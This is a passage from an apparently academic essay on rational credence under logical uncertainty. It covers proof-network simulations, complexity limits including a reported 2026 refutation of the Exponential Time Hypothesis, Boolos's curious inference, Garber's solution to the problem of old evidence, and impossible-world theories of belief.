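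To see how much this helps, Viteri and DeDeo mapped 48 proofs written with Coq and four texts written without machines: Euclid's geometry, Apollonius's *Conics*, Spinoza's *Ethics* and Wiles's paper. Each claim in a map is a point linked to every claim it uses. They then simulated a reader who accepts or rejects each claim and keeps changing their mind. The reader is more likely to accept a claim if they accept the claims it rests on or the claims that follow from it. Most people are surer that 1 + 1 = 2 than of any axioms for arithmetic, so a proof of it from the axioms makes the axioms more credible. The simulated reader starts with a mild tendency to accept claims, and their final degree of belief in the theorem is the share of the time they accept it.

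With a 1% chance of error at each link, the final degree of belief exceeded 0.99 for 36 of the 48 Coq proofs. The figure was 0.989 for the four colour theorem, which says that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions differ. Its proof was mapped as 12,407 claims, and a single chain of that length would have about a 1 in 10⁵⁴ chance of being sound.

The change was also sudden, with belief in many of the proofs jumping from uncertainty to near certainty as the error rate fell to roughly 10%. Viteri and DeDeo compare this with a phase transition, such as the point at which a cooling metal becomes magnetic. A path between two claims becomes less reliable as it gets longer, but the number of paths can grow as fast as their reliability falls. In a network where it does, adding claims makes the whole easier to believe. This is a prediction for certain kinds of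 network, not a pattern across the 48 proofs. The largest, a formal version of Euclid with 174,597 claims, reached 0.985, while a theorem of Pascal's with 150 claims reached 0.993. Wiles's paper reached only 0.941, partly because human authors don't mention every earlier result they rely on, so its map has fewer links.

Too much trust in conclusions can undo the effect. When the simulated reader judged a claim mostly by what followed from it and little by what supported it, doubts about the final theorem spread to the claims supporting it, and good axioms could not counteract them.

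The study may explain why mathematicians are confident, but it does not show that they should be. It simulates readers, and Viteri and DeDeo acknowledge that a proof with a real error could produce the same burst of confidence. They did not test this, because it would take a comparable collection of invalid proofs. Someone who believes a theorem only because of its proof would also be counting the same evidence twice if they used the theorem as a reason to trust the proof. A theorem supports its proof only to the extent that there is some other reason to believe the theorem, as with the flat-ring test of the cone formula.

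### Finding the right step

A student in 1990 could not have doubted any particular step of Wiles's proof, because the proof had not been written. In such cases, the doubt comes from not knowing whether a proof exists and may have little to do with the proof's length.

*What is the Normative Role of Logic?* (Field 2009) distinguishes two kinds of obvious inference. The first kind includes inferring A from "A and B", since anyone who thinks about "A and B" can hardly avoid thinking of A. The second kind includes inferring from "everything has property F" that a particular thing has F. This is just as obvious once someone points to the thing, but until then there may be infinitely many candidates, with no hint which one matters. Field argues that most hard proofs are hard because they require inferences of the second kind.

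The best example is only a few lines long. In the late nineteenth century it seemed plain that for every condition there is a set of exactly the things that meet it. Bertrand Russell considered the condition "is not a member of itself". If the principle is true, there is a set R such that, for every x,

x is a member of R if and only if x is not a member of x.

Since this holds for everything, it holds for R itself:

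R is a member of R if and only if R is not a member of R.

That is a contradiction, so the principle is false. Gottlob Frege had built a system for the foundations of arithmetic on an axiom that leads to the same contradiction, and he learned of the problem from a letter Russell sent him in 1902. Frege was one of the greatest logicians in history and could have checked the derivation in a minute, but he had not thought to apply the principle to that condition.

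Field also mentions the belief that no continuous curve could pass through every point of a square. Field says any rational person would have held this belief until Giuseppe Peano constructed such a curve, even though the belief contradicted principles of set theory that the same person might have accepted.

People often fail to see that a proof exists because there are so many possible sequences of steps. If a proof needs 20 choices and there are ten plausible candidates for each, there are 10²⁰ sequences to consider, and perhaps only one of them works. A reader of the finished proof only has to check the 20 choices that were made. So a proof that takes months to check can take centuries to find, and a long failure to find one is weak evidence that none exists.

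### Limits on any method

A cleverer person or a faster computer would search better, but some of the difficulty would remain for any searcher. The simplest case is propositional logic, which deals only with whole statements joined by words such as "and", "or" and "not". We can test mechanically whether A entails B by listing every way of making the basic statements true or false and checking whether any of them makes A true and B false. If none does, A entails B.

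Each additional basic statement doubles the number of rows in the list. With 30 statements, the list has about a billion rows, and a computer that checks a billion rows per second needs about a second. With 100 statements, the same computer needs about 40 trillion years.

Better methods than listing every row exist, but nobody has found one that is fast in every case, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. There is reason to think that no such method exists. To show that A does *not* entail B, it is enough to produce one row that makes A true and B false, which is quick to check. Problems whose "no" answers have short, easily checked evidence like this form a class called coNP. Propositional entailment is coNP-complete, which means that it belongs to coNP and that every other problem in the class can be quickly translated into it.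 A fast general method for entailment would therefore solve all of them quickly, including many that computer scientists have worked on for decades. It would also prove that P = NP, that is, that every problem whose "yes" answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. Most experts believe that P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it.

In *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons*, DeDeo (2024) adds that complexity theory suggests many theorems have only exponentially long proofs. DeDeo is puzzled that mathematicians nevertheless keep finding truths with proofs short enough to understand.

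These results concern whole classes of questions and do not explain why any particular entailment is hard. A program that just prints the right answer can settle any single question quickly. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, therefore argues that a theory of this kind of doubt has to consider how someone handles a whole set of questions.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

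Until October 2026 many computer scientists held a more precise view of how hard propositional questions are. The standard test problem is 3-SAT, which asks whether many clauses, each offering three alternatives such as "p or q or not r", can all be true together. One can turn any question about whether one propositional formula, A, entails another, B, into a 3-SAT question of proportional length by asking whether "A and not B" could be true.

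In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the hypothesis is that for some fixed number c above 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn), where n is the number of basic statements. If c were 0.1, every ten additional basic statements would double the minimum time for the hardest cases.

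The hypothesis is false. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced an algorithm found by one of its models, with a proof in Lean, and Anthropic then released a refutation of its own. The time these algorithms need is 2 raised to a power that grows in proportion to

n × log log n / √(log n)

As n increases, this power becomes an ever smaller fraction of n, so the number of additional statements needed to double the time keeps growing. The hypothesis implied a fixed limit on that number. Mathematicians posted simpler proofs within days, and a month later *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) described another.

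Researchers had used the hypothesis as a premise in hundreds of results. For instance, they had shown that if it is true, finding the largest group of mutually connected points in a network takes exponential time. These entailments still hold after the refutation, but because their premise is false, they no longer give any reason to believe their conclusions.

In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) recommend an older and weaker assumption, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990, and show that many of the old results survive under it with slightly weaker bounds. The assumption allows the exponent to be smaller than any fixed fraction of the formula's length L, but not as small as L^0.99 or any other power of L below 1. The new algorithms are consistent with this. Whether P equals NP remains open, and propositional entailment is still coNP-complete.

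The discovery also doesn't make any entailment easier to check in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the faster of OpenAI's two algorithms tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2^131071 statements and clauses. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, improved Anthropic's algorithm considerably and found that, even for formulas with few clauses, it overtakes the best older methods only at about 2^420 clauses, far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe. These algorithms have good growth rates but are not fast in practice. The two normally go together, which is why, as MacFie had noted, people usually expect an algorithm with a good growth rate to be fast.

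### Entailments with no usable proof

First-order logic, the logic of ZFC, adds words such as "every" and "some". Alonzo Church proved in 1936 that no mechanical method can correctly answer every question about entailment in this logic. A computer can generate all possible proofs in order of length, so if A entails B, it will eventually find a proof. If A does not entail B, the search may go on forever, and however long it has run, the lack of a proof does not show that the answer is no.

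So we cannot calculate how long to search for a proof before giving up. Suppose we could compute a limit on the length of the shortest proof, given the lengths of A and B. We could then generate every proof up to that limit and answer "no" if none worked. That would be a mechanical method for deciding entailment, and Church showed that no such method exists. Some short claims therefore follow from other short claims only by enormously long proofs.

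The philosopher George Boolos gave a striking example in "A Curious Inference" (1987). Three of its premises describe a function f on the whole numbers:

f(n, 1) = 2

f(1, x + 1) = f(1, x) + 2

f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x))

The other two premises are that 1 has a certain property D, and that whenever a number has D, so does the next one. The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has D. This obviously follows, since every whole number from 1 up has D if those two premises are true.

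But the function grows very fast. f(1, x) is 2x, f(2, x) is 2ˣ, and f(3, x) is a tower of x twos, each the exponent of the one below. f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 twos, and f(5, 5) is far larger. The direct proof goes from 1 to f(5, 5) one number at a time. Boolos showed that every first-order proof in a standard system, however clever, has at least f(4, 4) symbols, so nobody could ever write one down.

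Boolos also gave a proof of about a page in second-order logic, which allows general statements about sets or properties of numbers. The proof takes the set of numbers reachable from 1 by repeatedly adding 1, shows that applying f to members of the set always gives a member of the set, and concludes that f(5, 5) is a member and so has D. *Truth Without Comprehension* (2025) refers to related results in proof theory, which show that the long proofs of some truths cannot be shortened much within a given system. A stronger system can sometimes provide a much shorter proof, as second-order logic does here.

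Boolos's example also counts against measuring doubt by the length of a formal proof. On the step-error model, a reader with any constant risk of error per step would have almost no chance of following the first-order proof without a mistake. Yet people who read Boolos's one-page argument can be almost certain of the entailment. Their remaining doubt is about that argument and the principles about sets it uses.

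Field considers a computer program that assigns a credence to every sentence in the language of arithmetic and, as coherence demands, gives credence 1 to every logical truth. Field shows that such a program must also give credence 1 to some sentence that is inconsistent with Robinson arithmetic, a short list of axioms about addition and multiplication that is much weaker than Peano arithmetic.

To see why, let Q be the conjunction of those axioms, and suppose the program never gave 1 to anything inconsistent with Q. If Q entails a sentence S, then "not Q, or S" is a logical truth, so the program would give it 1. If Q entails that S is false, then "not Q, or S" is inconsistent with Q, so the program would give it less than 1. Checking the program's credence in "not Q, or S" would therefore separate the sentences Q proves from those it refutes. Logicians have extended Church's argument to show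 that no program can do this.

If the program is otherwise coherent and gives probability 1 to a sentence that is inconsistent with Q, it must give 0 to Q, and so be certain that some of the simplest axioms of arithmetic are false. Even a program with unlimited time and memory therefore cannot be logically omniscient unless it rules out elementary arithmetic. Field, who is "a Bayesian, of sorts", concludes that a theory of rational credence should not focus on probability functions at all.

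## Giving the entailment claim a probability of its own

Field's program had problems because it required credence 1 in every logical truth in the language of arithmetic. In 1983, Daniel Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, kept the probability axioms but applied them to a much simpler language. In this language, "A entails B" is a claim like any other, and a coherent agent can give it a credence of, say, 0.8.

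Philosophers who treat credences as probabilities often imagine a perfect reasoner whose language can express all of science and mathematics. Garber instead thought of the theory of credences as a "hand-held calculator". A scientist enters only the claims that matter to the problem, and the calculator works out how credences in those claims should relate to one another.

### How the method works

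Suppose the problem involves a hypothesis A and an observation B. Garber treats each as an atomic sentence, meaning one whose inner structure plays no part in the calculation, and adds a third atomic sentence, "A entails B". The scientist uses the meanings of all three sentences to choose initial credences, but the calculation itself doesn't use those meanings.

Each way of making the three sentences true or false counts as a possible state, so there are eight. "A entails B" is true in four of them and false in the other four. In Kolmogorov's framework, an entailment claim had to be true in every state or in none, so its probability was always 1 or 0. Here it can have any probability, because the agent can divide their credence between the two groups of states. The agent must still be certain of tautologies such as "A entails B, or it doesn't", which are true in all eight.

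So far, nothing connects the third sentence with the other two. Garber therefore requires the agent to respect modus ponens, the rule that takes us from A and "A entails B" to B:

P(A and B and "A entails B") = P(A and "A entails B")

This removes all credence from the state in which A is true, "A entails B" is true and B is false. So someone who is certain that A entails B and gives A some credence must have P(B | A) = 1. Someone who learns that A entails B and that B is false must reject A, and so must someone who learns that A entails two contradictory claims.

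The condition also means that the credence in "A entails B" cannot exceed the credence in "not A, or B". The agent whom the bookie exploited earlier had credences of 0.9 in A and 0.7 in B, and so at least 0.2 in "A and not B". By Garber's standard, this agent is coherent as long as their credence that A entails B is no higher than 0.8. The bookie can still take their money, but the losses no longer show incoherence, because Garber counts the outcome in which the agent would have won as possible.

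Garber then proves that the axioms and the new condition allow uncertainty about entailment, even in a language with infinitely many atomic sentences. At least one probability assignment that satisfies them gives every sentence of the form "A entails B" a value strictly between 0 and 1, unless A and "not B" are both tautologies. In that case the agent is certain that A is true and B is false, so "A entails B" must get 0.

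Unless A is a tautology or a contradiction, the proof can use a strange assignment that makes "A entails B" true exactly when A is false. The condition then holds trivially, because A and "A entails B" are never true together. This shows that the rules permit doubt, but nobody should reason this way, because anyone who did would conclude that a theory is false on learning that it entails something.

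Garber's agent must be certain that every tautology is true, but may doubt whether it is a tautology. For example, the agent must be certain that "It isn't both raining and windy, or it is raining" is true, but may doubt that it is a tautology, and so doubt that "it is raining and windy" entails "it is raining". Sprenger (2015), in *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, therefore goes too far in taking the theorem to show that one can coherently be uncertain even about tautologies. Garber admits that doubting such a simple entailment looks odd, and offers an optional rule that gives entailments of this kind a credence of 1. The rule would affect few of the entailments that interest scientists, which usually depend on more than "and", "or" and "not".

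Garber describes knowledge of these tautologies as "a far cry from logical omniscience". It can still be a demanding requirement, since no known method recognises them quickly in every case. But three atomic sentences give only eight states to check, and the approach is meant for problems of about that size.

### The entailment as one more premise

Under Garber's condition, B has to be at least as probable as the combination of A and "A entails B". That combination has a minimum probability of its own, which Richard Jeffrey, in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, traces back to the nineteenth-century logician George Boole. If one claim has probability 0.9 and another 0.8, they must both be true with probability at least 0.7, because otherwise the probabilities of all the cases would add up to more than 1. Therefore

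P(B) ≥ P(A) + P("A entails B") − 1

Someone with a credence of 0.9 in A and 0.8 that A entails B must have a credence of at least 0.7 in B, because the uncertainty of B can be at most the sum of the other two uncertainties, 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. This is Adams's limit on the uncertainty of a conclusion, with the entailment counted as one more premise.

John had to be at least 98% sure that Dullard was lecturing because he had no doubt that this followed from his premises. If he had been only 95% sure that it followed, the minimum would have been 93%.

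The 1990 student had a credence of 0.9 in Fermat's last theorem and 0.8 that it followed from the axioms, which satisfies all of Garber's rules. A credence of 0.7 in the theorem would break the rules, because the student was certain of the axioms and would then be more confident that the theorem followed from them than that it was true.

The limit depends on the agent seeing that A and "A entails B" together entail B. Garber makes this a rule of the system, because adding it as another premise would raise the same question about that premise, and so on without end. The language couldn't express such a premise anyway, because it doesn't allow one entailment claim inside another.

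### Mercury's orbit

Garber developed the method to solve a problem about scientific evidence. The point in Mercury's orbit closest to the Sun shifts slowly over the centuries. By the mid-nineteenth century, astronomers knew that it shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Einstein found that general relativity accounts for the difference, and this is one of the best-known pieces of evidence for the theory.

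In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out that the standard account of evidence cannot explain why. On that account, evidence E supports a theory T if P(T | E) is higher than P(T). Bayes' theorem, which follows from the definition of conditional probability, says that

P(T | E) = P(T) × P(E | T) / P(E)

By 1915 the orbit was already known, so P(E) was 1. Anything certain remains certain when we suppose that the theory is true, so P(E | T) was also 1. P(T | E) was therefore equal to P(T), and the orbit gave the theory no support. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence.

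Garber answers that Einstein's confidence rose because he learned that the theory entails the orbit, given suitable background assumptions. A logically omniscient physicist would have seen this as soon as the theory was proposed and taken it into account in their first credence in the theory. Garber thinks the orbit would give such a physicist no further support for the theory. The same goes for an ordinary physicist who designs a theory to produce a known result.

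The agent can learn an entailment in the same way as any other fact, by replacing each credence with their credence conditional on what they have learned. The statistician I. J. Good had suggested a different method, in which an agent who discovers that T entails E sets P(E | T) to 1 and then adjusts their other credences until they are coherent again. Garber objects that the agent could make this adjustment in many ways, some of which raise the credence in T while others lower it. In the case of Mercury, P(E | T) is already 1, so Good's method would change nothing.

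With Garber's method, the effect of the discovery depends on the agent's earlier credences. For example, two physicists might both know the orbit and have a credence of 0.2 in the theory and 0.4 that it entails the orbit.

| | First physicist | Second physicist |
|---|---|---|
| Theory true, and it entails the orbit | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Theory true, but it doesn't entail the orbit | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Theory false, but it entails the orbit | 0.25 | 0.35 |
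| Theory false, and it doesn't entail the orbit | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| **Credence in the theory after learning the entailment** | **0.375** | **0.125** |

The first physicist's new credence is 0.15 / 0.40, or 0.375, and the second's is 0.05 / 0.40, or 0.125. The same discovery therefore makes the first physicist more confident and the second less confident. Both physicists are coherent and satisfy Garber's condition, which doesn't constrain them here because the orbit is certain in any case.

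The physicists differ in how likely they think it is that the theory is true and the entailment holds. If the two were independent, the probability of both would be 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.08. A physicist who gives both a higher probability than this will become more confident in the theory on learning of the entailment, and one who gives both a lower probability will become less confident. Garber proves that, for almost any theory and any piece of old evidence, there are credences on which this discovery raises confidence in the theory, whatever the starting credences in the theory and the entailment, as long as neither is 0 or 1. But this shows only that the discovery *can* raise confidence in the theory.

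Learning that a theory entails a known fact shouldn't always raise the theory's probability. Jeffrey imagines a theory of acupuncture that turns out to imply the correct value of the gravitational red shift, the stretching of light by gravity. This would count against the theory, because an acupuncture theory that implies this probably implies everything, and is therefore inconsistent. Garber admitted that he found it "impossible to specify in any illuminating way" when entailing a known fact should support a theory.

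### When the discovery should raise confidence

Jeffrey suggested an answer based on Isaac Newton, who probably expected his theory of gravitation to imply the truth about the tides before he knew in detail what that truth was. Jeffrey considers an agent who would not become less confident in a theory after learning only that it implies *something* about a subject, whether true or false. Learning that the theory implies the truth about the subject must then make the agent more confident in it, unless they were already sure that it implied nothing false about the subject.

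Suppose a physicist has a credence of 0.2 in general relativity. They think there is a 0.3 probability that the theory implies the observed orbit, a 0.3 probability that it implies a different orbit, and a 0.4 probability that it implies neither. If learning only that it implies one orbit or another would leave their credence at 0.2, then the probability that the theory is true and implies an orbit is 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.12. A theory that implies the wrong orbit is false, so all of that 0.12 belongs to the case in which the theory implies the observed orbit. Learning that it does therefore raises the physicist's credence to 0.12 / 0.3, or 0.4.

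John Earman noticed that Jeffrey's condition requires the credence to at least double whenever the right and wrong implications are equally likely, as they are here. So no theory with a starting credence above 0.5 can meet the condition in such a case. Sprenger also rejects the reason for the condition. Making definite claims about the tides makes a theory sensible to work on, but not more likely to be true, because, as Karl Popper stressed, a theory that makes more claims can be wrong in more ways.

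Jeffrey asks only that the news not lower confidence, but even this is a strong demand. The physicist in the example has learned that the theory may well imply the wrong orbit, which would refute it. They can keep their credence at 0.2 only if they already think the theory is much more likely to be true if it implies the right orbit.

Earman proposed a simpler condition: the theory is more credible if it entails the evidence than if it entails neither the evidence nor its negation. Since a theory that entails the negation of a known fact is false, the result follows immediately. Sprenger objects that this condition assumes nearly everything that needed explaining.

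Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson added a rival theory. Their conditions require a theory to be more credible when it alone explains the evidence than when neither theory does or only its rival does. It must also be more credible when both explain the evidence than when only its rival does, and at least as credible as when neither does. Suppose a physicist's credence in general relativity would be 0.6 if it alone explained the orbit, 0.3 if both theories did, 0.2 if neither did, and 0.05 if only the rival did. If the physicist learns that general relativity explains the orbit, her credence will be between 0.3 and 0.6. If she learns that it doesn't, her credence will be between 0.05 and 0.2. The conditions also cover explanations that fall short of entailment. They are plausible, but they assume that explaining the evidence counts in a theory's favour.

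In his own proposal, Sprenger justifies this by considering how likely the orbit would seem to someone who did not already know about it. Colin Howson had earlier suggested removing old evidence from an agent's beliefs in this way. For this person, the orbit is certain if the theory is true and accounts for it. If the theory is false, the orbit is equally likely whether or not the theory accounts for it. If the theory is true but doesn't account for the orbit, the orbit's probability is sufficiently far from certainty.

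Suppose this person has a credence of 0.2 in the theory and 0.5 that it accounts for the orbit, and treats these as independent. The orbit has a probability of 1 if the theory is true and accounts for it, and 0.25 otherwise.

| | Credence | Probability of the orbit | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory true, accounts for the orbit | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Theory true, doesn't account for it | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
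| Theory false, accounts for the orbit | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Theory false, doesn't account for it | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.1 |

Learning about the orbit alone raises the credence in the theory to 0.125 / 0.325, or about 0.38. Also learning that the theory accounts for the orbit raises the credence to 0.1 / 0.2, or 0.5. The theory gains support because, if true, it would have made an otherwise unlikely orbit certain. The person did not assume that true theories are more likely to account for the orbit.

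Pregel (2023) objects that Einstein did know about the orbit, and that the task was to explain how his confidence rose while he knew about it. A defender could answer that the rise from 0.38 to 0.5 happens after the imagined person has learned about the orbit. But this describes Einstein only if his credences in 1915 were the ones he would have reached by starting without knowledge of the orbit and then learning about it. Sprenger himself points out when discussing Howson's proposal that a scientist who didn't know the evidence might never have thought of the theory.

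Eva and Hartmann (2019), in *On the Origins of Old Evidence*, propose that a theory gains support when scientists become more confident that it is the *only* way to account for what they already know. Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, argues that no method of Garber's kind can solve the problem, and that ordinary probability theory already had a solution.

Glymour, who had raised the problem, agreed that the discovery of a connection between theory and evidence is what matters. But he thought philosophers should study the connection itself, and that credences were a side issue. On his account, evidence supports a hypothesis if one can calculate an instance of the hypothesis from the evidence, using other assumptions. Garber replied that with suitable assumptions, one can connect almost any evidence with almost any hypothesis, even sociological data with an equation in physics. Scientists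 take some of these connections seriously and ignore the rest, and credences can represent the difference.

### Where the starting credences come from

One objection to Bayesian accounts of reasoning is that they have no prior probabilities for claims of the form "A implies B", and so cannot describe what happens when someone notices an implication. Garber's theory includes these priors but gives very little guidance on what they should be, and careless choices can have large effects.

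Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.5 in each of ten independent claims, then learns that the first entails the second, the second entails the third, and so on up to the tenth. Before the agent learned this, there were 1,024 ways for the claims to be true or false. Now only 11 are left, because if any claim is true, all the later ones must be true as well. If the agent had thought each entailment equally likely in every state that Garber's condition allows, these 11 are equally probable. The tenth claim is true in ten of them and the first in only one, so the agent's credence in the tenth rises to 0.91 and its credence in the first falls to 0.09.

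This is not absurd, since a claim with nine consequences has nine more ways of being wrong. But the agent's confidence in a claim then depends heavily on which entailments they happen to look for. They will end up confident of it if they look only for claims that entail it, and doubtful if they look only for its consequences. With the same kind of starting credences, Einstein would also gain no confidence in his theory from learning that it entails Mercury's motion, because these credences make the entailment just as likely whether the theory is true or false.

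Another question is why an agent misses an entailment in the first place. Schwarz describes a chess player who can see where every piece could move but misses a checkmate until someone explains it. The explanation contains no new facts, because the player had only failed to put together what they already knew. Schwarz complains that many formal theories model the outward signs of such failures and ignore how people store and retrieve information. Garber's calculator is open to this complaint, since it represents a missed entailment as one more unknown fact. *Fragmentation and Old Evidence* offers an alternative in which people keep their beliefs in separate fragments and don't always use them together.

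### Whether the new sentence is about entailment

Garber's condition is true of entailment, but also of many other relations. Garber notes that it holds if "A entails B" means "A and B". Jeffrey adds that it holds if the sentence means that "A and not B" has probability 0. In the assignment Garber used in his proof, the sentence was in most cases equivalent to "not A". Learning the sentence would have made Einstein certain of general relativity if it meant "A and B", but certain that the theory was false if it meant "not A".

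Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane used a formula about a die to argue that the method can change the subject. In a simple case of this kind, someone rolls a fair die and hides the result, n. Let F be the claim that

n² − 5n + 6 = 0

The formula F is true if n is 2 or 3 and false otherwise, so its chance of being true is 1/3. An agent who hasn't solved the equation might treat F as an atomic sentence and give it a credence of 0.5 whatever the die shows. They would then count it as possible that the die shows 1 and F is true, even though 1 − 5 + 6 is 2, not 0. These credences are coherent by the standards of the calculator. But nothing in the calculation makes F a claim about the die, and the agent should have exactly the same credences if F were the claim that a coin tossed beside the die had landed heads.

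Garber can reply that the meaning of F influences the credences the agent puts into the calculator, and that the agent can add further rules. An agent who works out that the formula fails for 1 must give zero credence to "the die shows 1, and F is true". After checking all six numbers, they must give F a credence of exactly 1/3, and no doubt about the formula is left to represent.

Entailment raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. Garber's condition doesn't guarantee, for example, that if A entails B and B entails C, then A entails C. An agent who is sure that A and B are both false could be 90% confident of each of the first two entailments and 10% confident of the third. Garber allows adding a rule against this, and others like it, but warns that each new rule leaves the agent less free to doubt and closer to logical omniscience.

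## Weaker rules for agents who do not know all of logic

Garber kept the probability axioms and applied them to a simpler language. Other philosophers have changed the axioms so that an agent has to respect some logical facts and may doubt the rest. It is difficult to choose which facts the agent must respect. If the rules cover too many, they again require certainty about theorems that nobody has proved, and if they cover too few, almost any set of credences satisfies them.

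### Respecting only the logic one knows

Ian Hacking made the simplest proposal in a 1967 paper. Under it, you have to be certain of a logical truth only if you know that it is one, and your credence that one or the other of two claims is true has to equal the sum of your credences in each only if you know that the claims exclude each other.

*Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew 2020) develops this into a fuller theory. A world is "personally possible" for you if nothing you have observed, heard or reasoned out has ruled it out. Your credences have to fit together as probabilities over those worlds, some of which may be logically impossible. Suppose you have credences in three sentences, A, B and C, where C is a long-winded way of saying "A or B".

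| What you have noticed | Worlds left | What your credences must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | No constraint |
| C says "A or B" | 4 | C is at least as probable as A and as B, and at most as probable as their sum |
| Also, A and B exclude each other | 3 | C is exactly as probable as the sum of A and B |

Until you notice what C says, you may have a credence of 0.6 in A and 0.2 in C. Afterwards you may not.

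Pettigrew defends this rule by reinterpreting the betting and accuracy arguments. On both arguments, your credences are irrational if some alternative would do better in every possible world, so the result depends on which worlds count. If only the actual world counted, losing any bet would be irrational. We also can't count only the ways the world could really have been. The civil rights leader Stokely Carmichael later took the name Kwame Ture. Someone who doesn't know this can reasonably leave open that Carmichael was a protégé of the activist Ella Baker and Ture was not, although nothing could have made that true. Pettigrew concludes that the worlds that count are the ones you haven't ruled out, because being rational means doing the best you can from your own limited point of view.

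By this standard, the agent whom the bookie exploited, with credences of 0.9 in A and 0.7 in B, did nothing irrational, because they had not ruled out the outcome in which they would have won. When they discover that A entails B, they should drop the worlds where A is true and B false, and scale up the rest. Suppose they had given 0.65 to both claims being true, 0.25 to A alone, 0.05 to B alone and 0.05 to neither. Dropping the 0.25 leaves 0.75, so the new credence in A is 0.65 / 0.75, or about 0.87, and the new credence in B is 0.70 / 0.75, or about 0.93. But if the division was 0.70, 0.20, 0 and 0.10, both credences become 0.875. An agent who has never considered whether A and B are both true may have no particular division in mind, and the rule doesn't specify which one to use.

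This kind of learning would not have helped Einstein, who already gave no credence to worlds in which Mercury's orbit was different. Pettigrew keeps Garber's method for such cases.

A rule that applies only to the logic people know seems to reward them for not thinking. In a passage that Field quotes, John MacFarlane objects that this is backwards, because we seek logical knowledge to find out what we already ought to believe. Pettigrew replies with I. J. Good's theorem about the value of information. You should reason further whenever you expect the improvement in your later decisions to be worth more than the resources the reasoning uses. We can therefore criticise Savage's bettor for refusing to compute the digit of π if it costs $50, but not if it costs $95. We can also criticise almost anyone who doubts that "neither A nor B" implies "not A", since seeing this takes only a moment. An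 agent whose reasoning used no resources would have to be logically omniscient, but could reasonably be ignorant of many facts, because making observations might still use resources.

This seems to me the right kind of answer to MacFarlane, but the rule has two weaknesses that it does not touch.

The first concerns certainty, because the rule requires a credence of 1 once your reasoning has ruled out every world in which a claim is false. But Christensen was right not to bet his house on a theorem he had proved, even though he had checked the proof several times. If he had ruled out the worlds in which the theorem was false, the rule implies that he should have taken the bet. If he had not, it is hard to see how anyone ever rules out such worlds for a complex theorem. Pettigrew deliberately leaves open when a piece of reasoning rules out a world.

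The second problem concerns separate discoveries. Suppose you learn on Monday that A entails L, so you drop the worlds where A is true and L is false. On Tuesday you learn that L entails B, so you drop the worlds where L is true and B is false. No remaining world makes A true and B false, so your credence in B must now be at least as high as your credence in A, even if you have never put the two discoveries together. This suggests that a claim can become true in all your remaining worlds without your realising it, which Pettigrew denies. A person who learned the steps of a long proof one at a time, over several years, would have to accept the conclusion even if they had not noticed that the steps formed a proof.

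### Impossible worlds

The idea of using logically impossible worlds is older than Pettigrew's theory. In the standard logic of belief, a person believes whatever is true in every world they think may be the actual one. These worlds obey the laws of logic, so the person believes every consequence of their beliefs. The logician Jaakko Hintikka proposed adding worlds that break some of the laws. Galema (2025), in *Explicit belief, Justification terms and Quasi-consistent evidence*, relays the computer scientist Moshe Vardi's objection that this may only replace omniscience in one logic with omniscience in another. For example, if the added worlds still obey modus ponens, the person believes everything that modus ponens can reach from their beliefs, however many steps it takes. But if the worlds obey no laws at all, nothing follows from the person's beliefs.

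The philosopher Robbie Williams applied a similar idea to credences and called the result doxastic probabilism. Williams was concerned with doubts about elementary logic, such as those raised by the sentence "This sentence is not true". If it is true, then it is not true, and if it is not true, then it is true. Some philosophers respond by giving up the principle that every claim is either true or not true, while others keep the principle and look for another solution. Someone undecided between these responses might reasonably give the principle a middling credence in this case, but the ordinary axioms forbid that. Williams's rule is that you must be certain of whatever is true in every world that might be actual as far as you are concerned, and your credences must add up over those worlds.

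Dogramaci objects that nobody could ever break this rule. A person might give rain a credence of 0.5, snow 0.5, and "rain or snow" only 0.75. If they think rain and snow exclude each other, they have broken the rule. But we can always say instead that they consider it possible for it to both rain and snow. Similarly, a student who is certain that he is thinking but unsure whether he exists may consider it possible to think without existing. Dogramaci argues that we should never call someone irrational when we can make sense of their credences just by supposing that they recognize one more possibility.

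Pettigrew defends Hacking's version against this objection. Even if there is no claim that *everyone* must be certain of, some people may still have to be certain of some claims. Pettigrew, for example, has proved many times that "if p then q" implies "if not q then not p", so he has ruled out the worlds in which it doesn't. If some lapse left him with a credence of 0.5 in that implication, he would be breaking the rule. This works because, in Pettigrew's account, what is possible for a person depends on the reasoning they have actually done, so we cannot add a possibility just to excuse an odd credence.

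Williams takes possible worlds for an agent as basic, and so needs some other limit on what those worlds can be. In comments on Dogramaci's paper, Williams suggested that a person can accept a logic, and that only the possibilities of that logic are then open to them, whatever they say. But a person who accepts classical logic and is confident of some axioms would then have to be confident of every theorem that follows from them. Williams acknowledges that the rule constrains no one without such a limit, but that this limit brings back logical omniscience about hard theorems.

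### Coherence within a limited set of sentences

Haim Gaifman proposed in 2004 that an agent's credences need to be coherent only within a limited set of sentences, and only by the standards of a restricted logic. Roughly, a proof in this logic can use only sentences from the set. The agent has to respect any entailment that can be proved this way, but may doubt the others.

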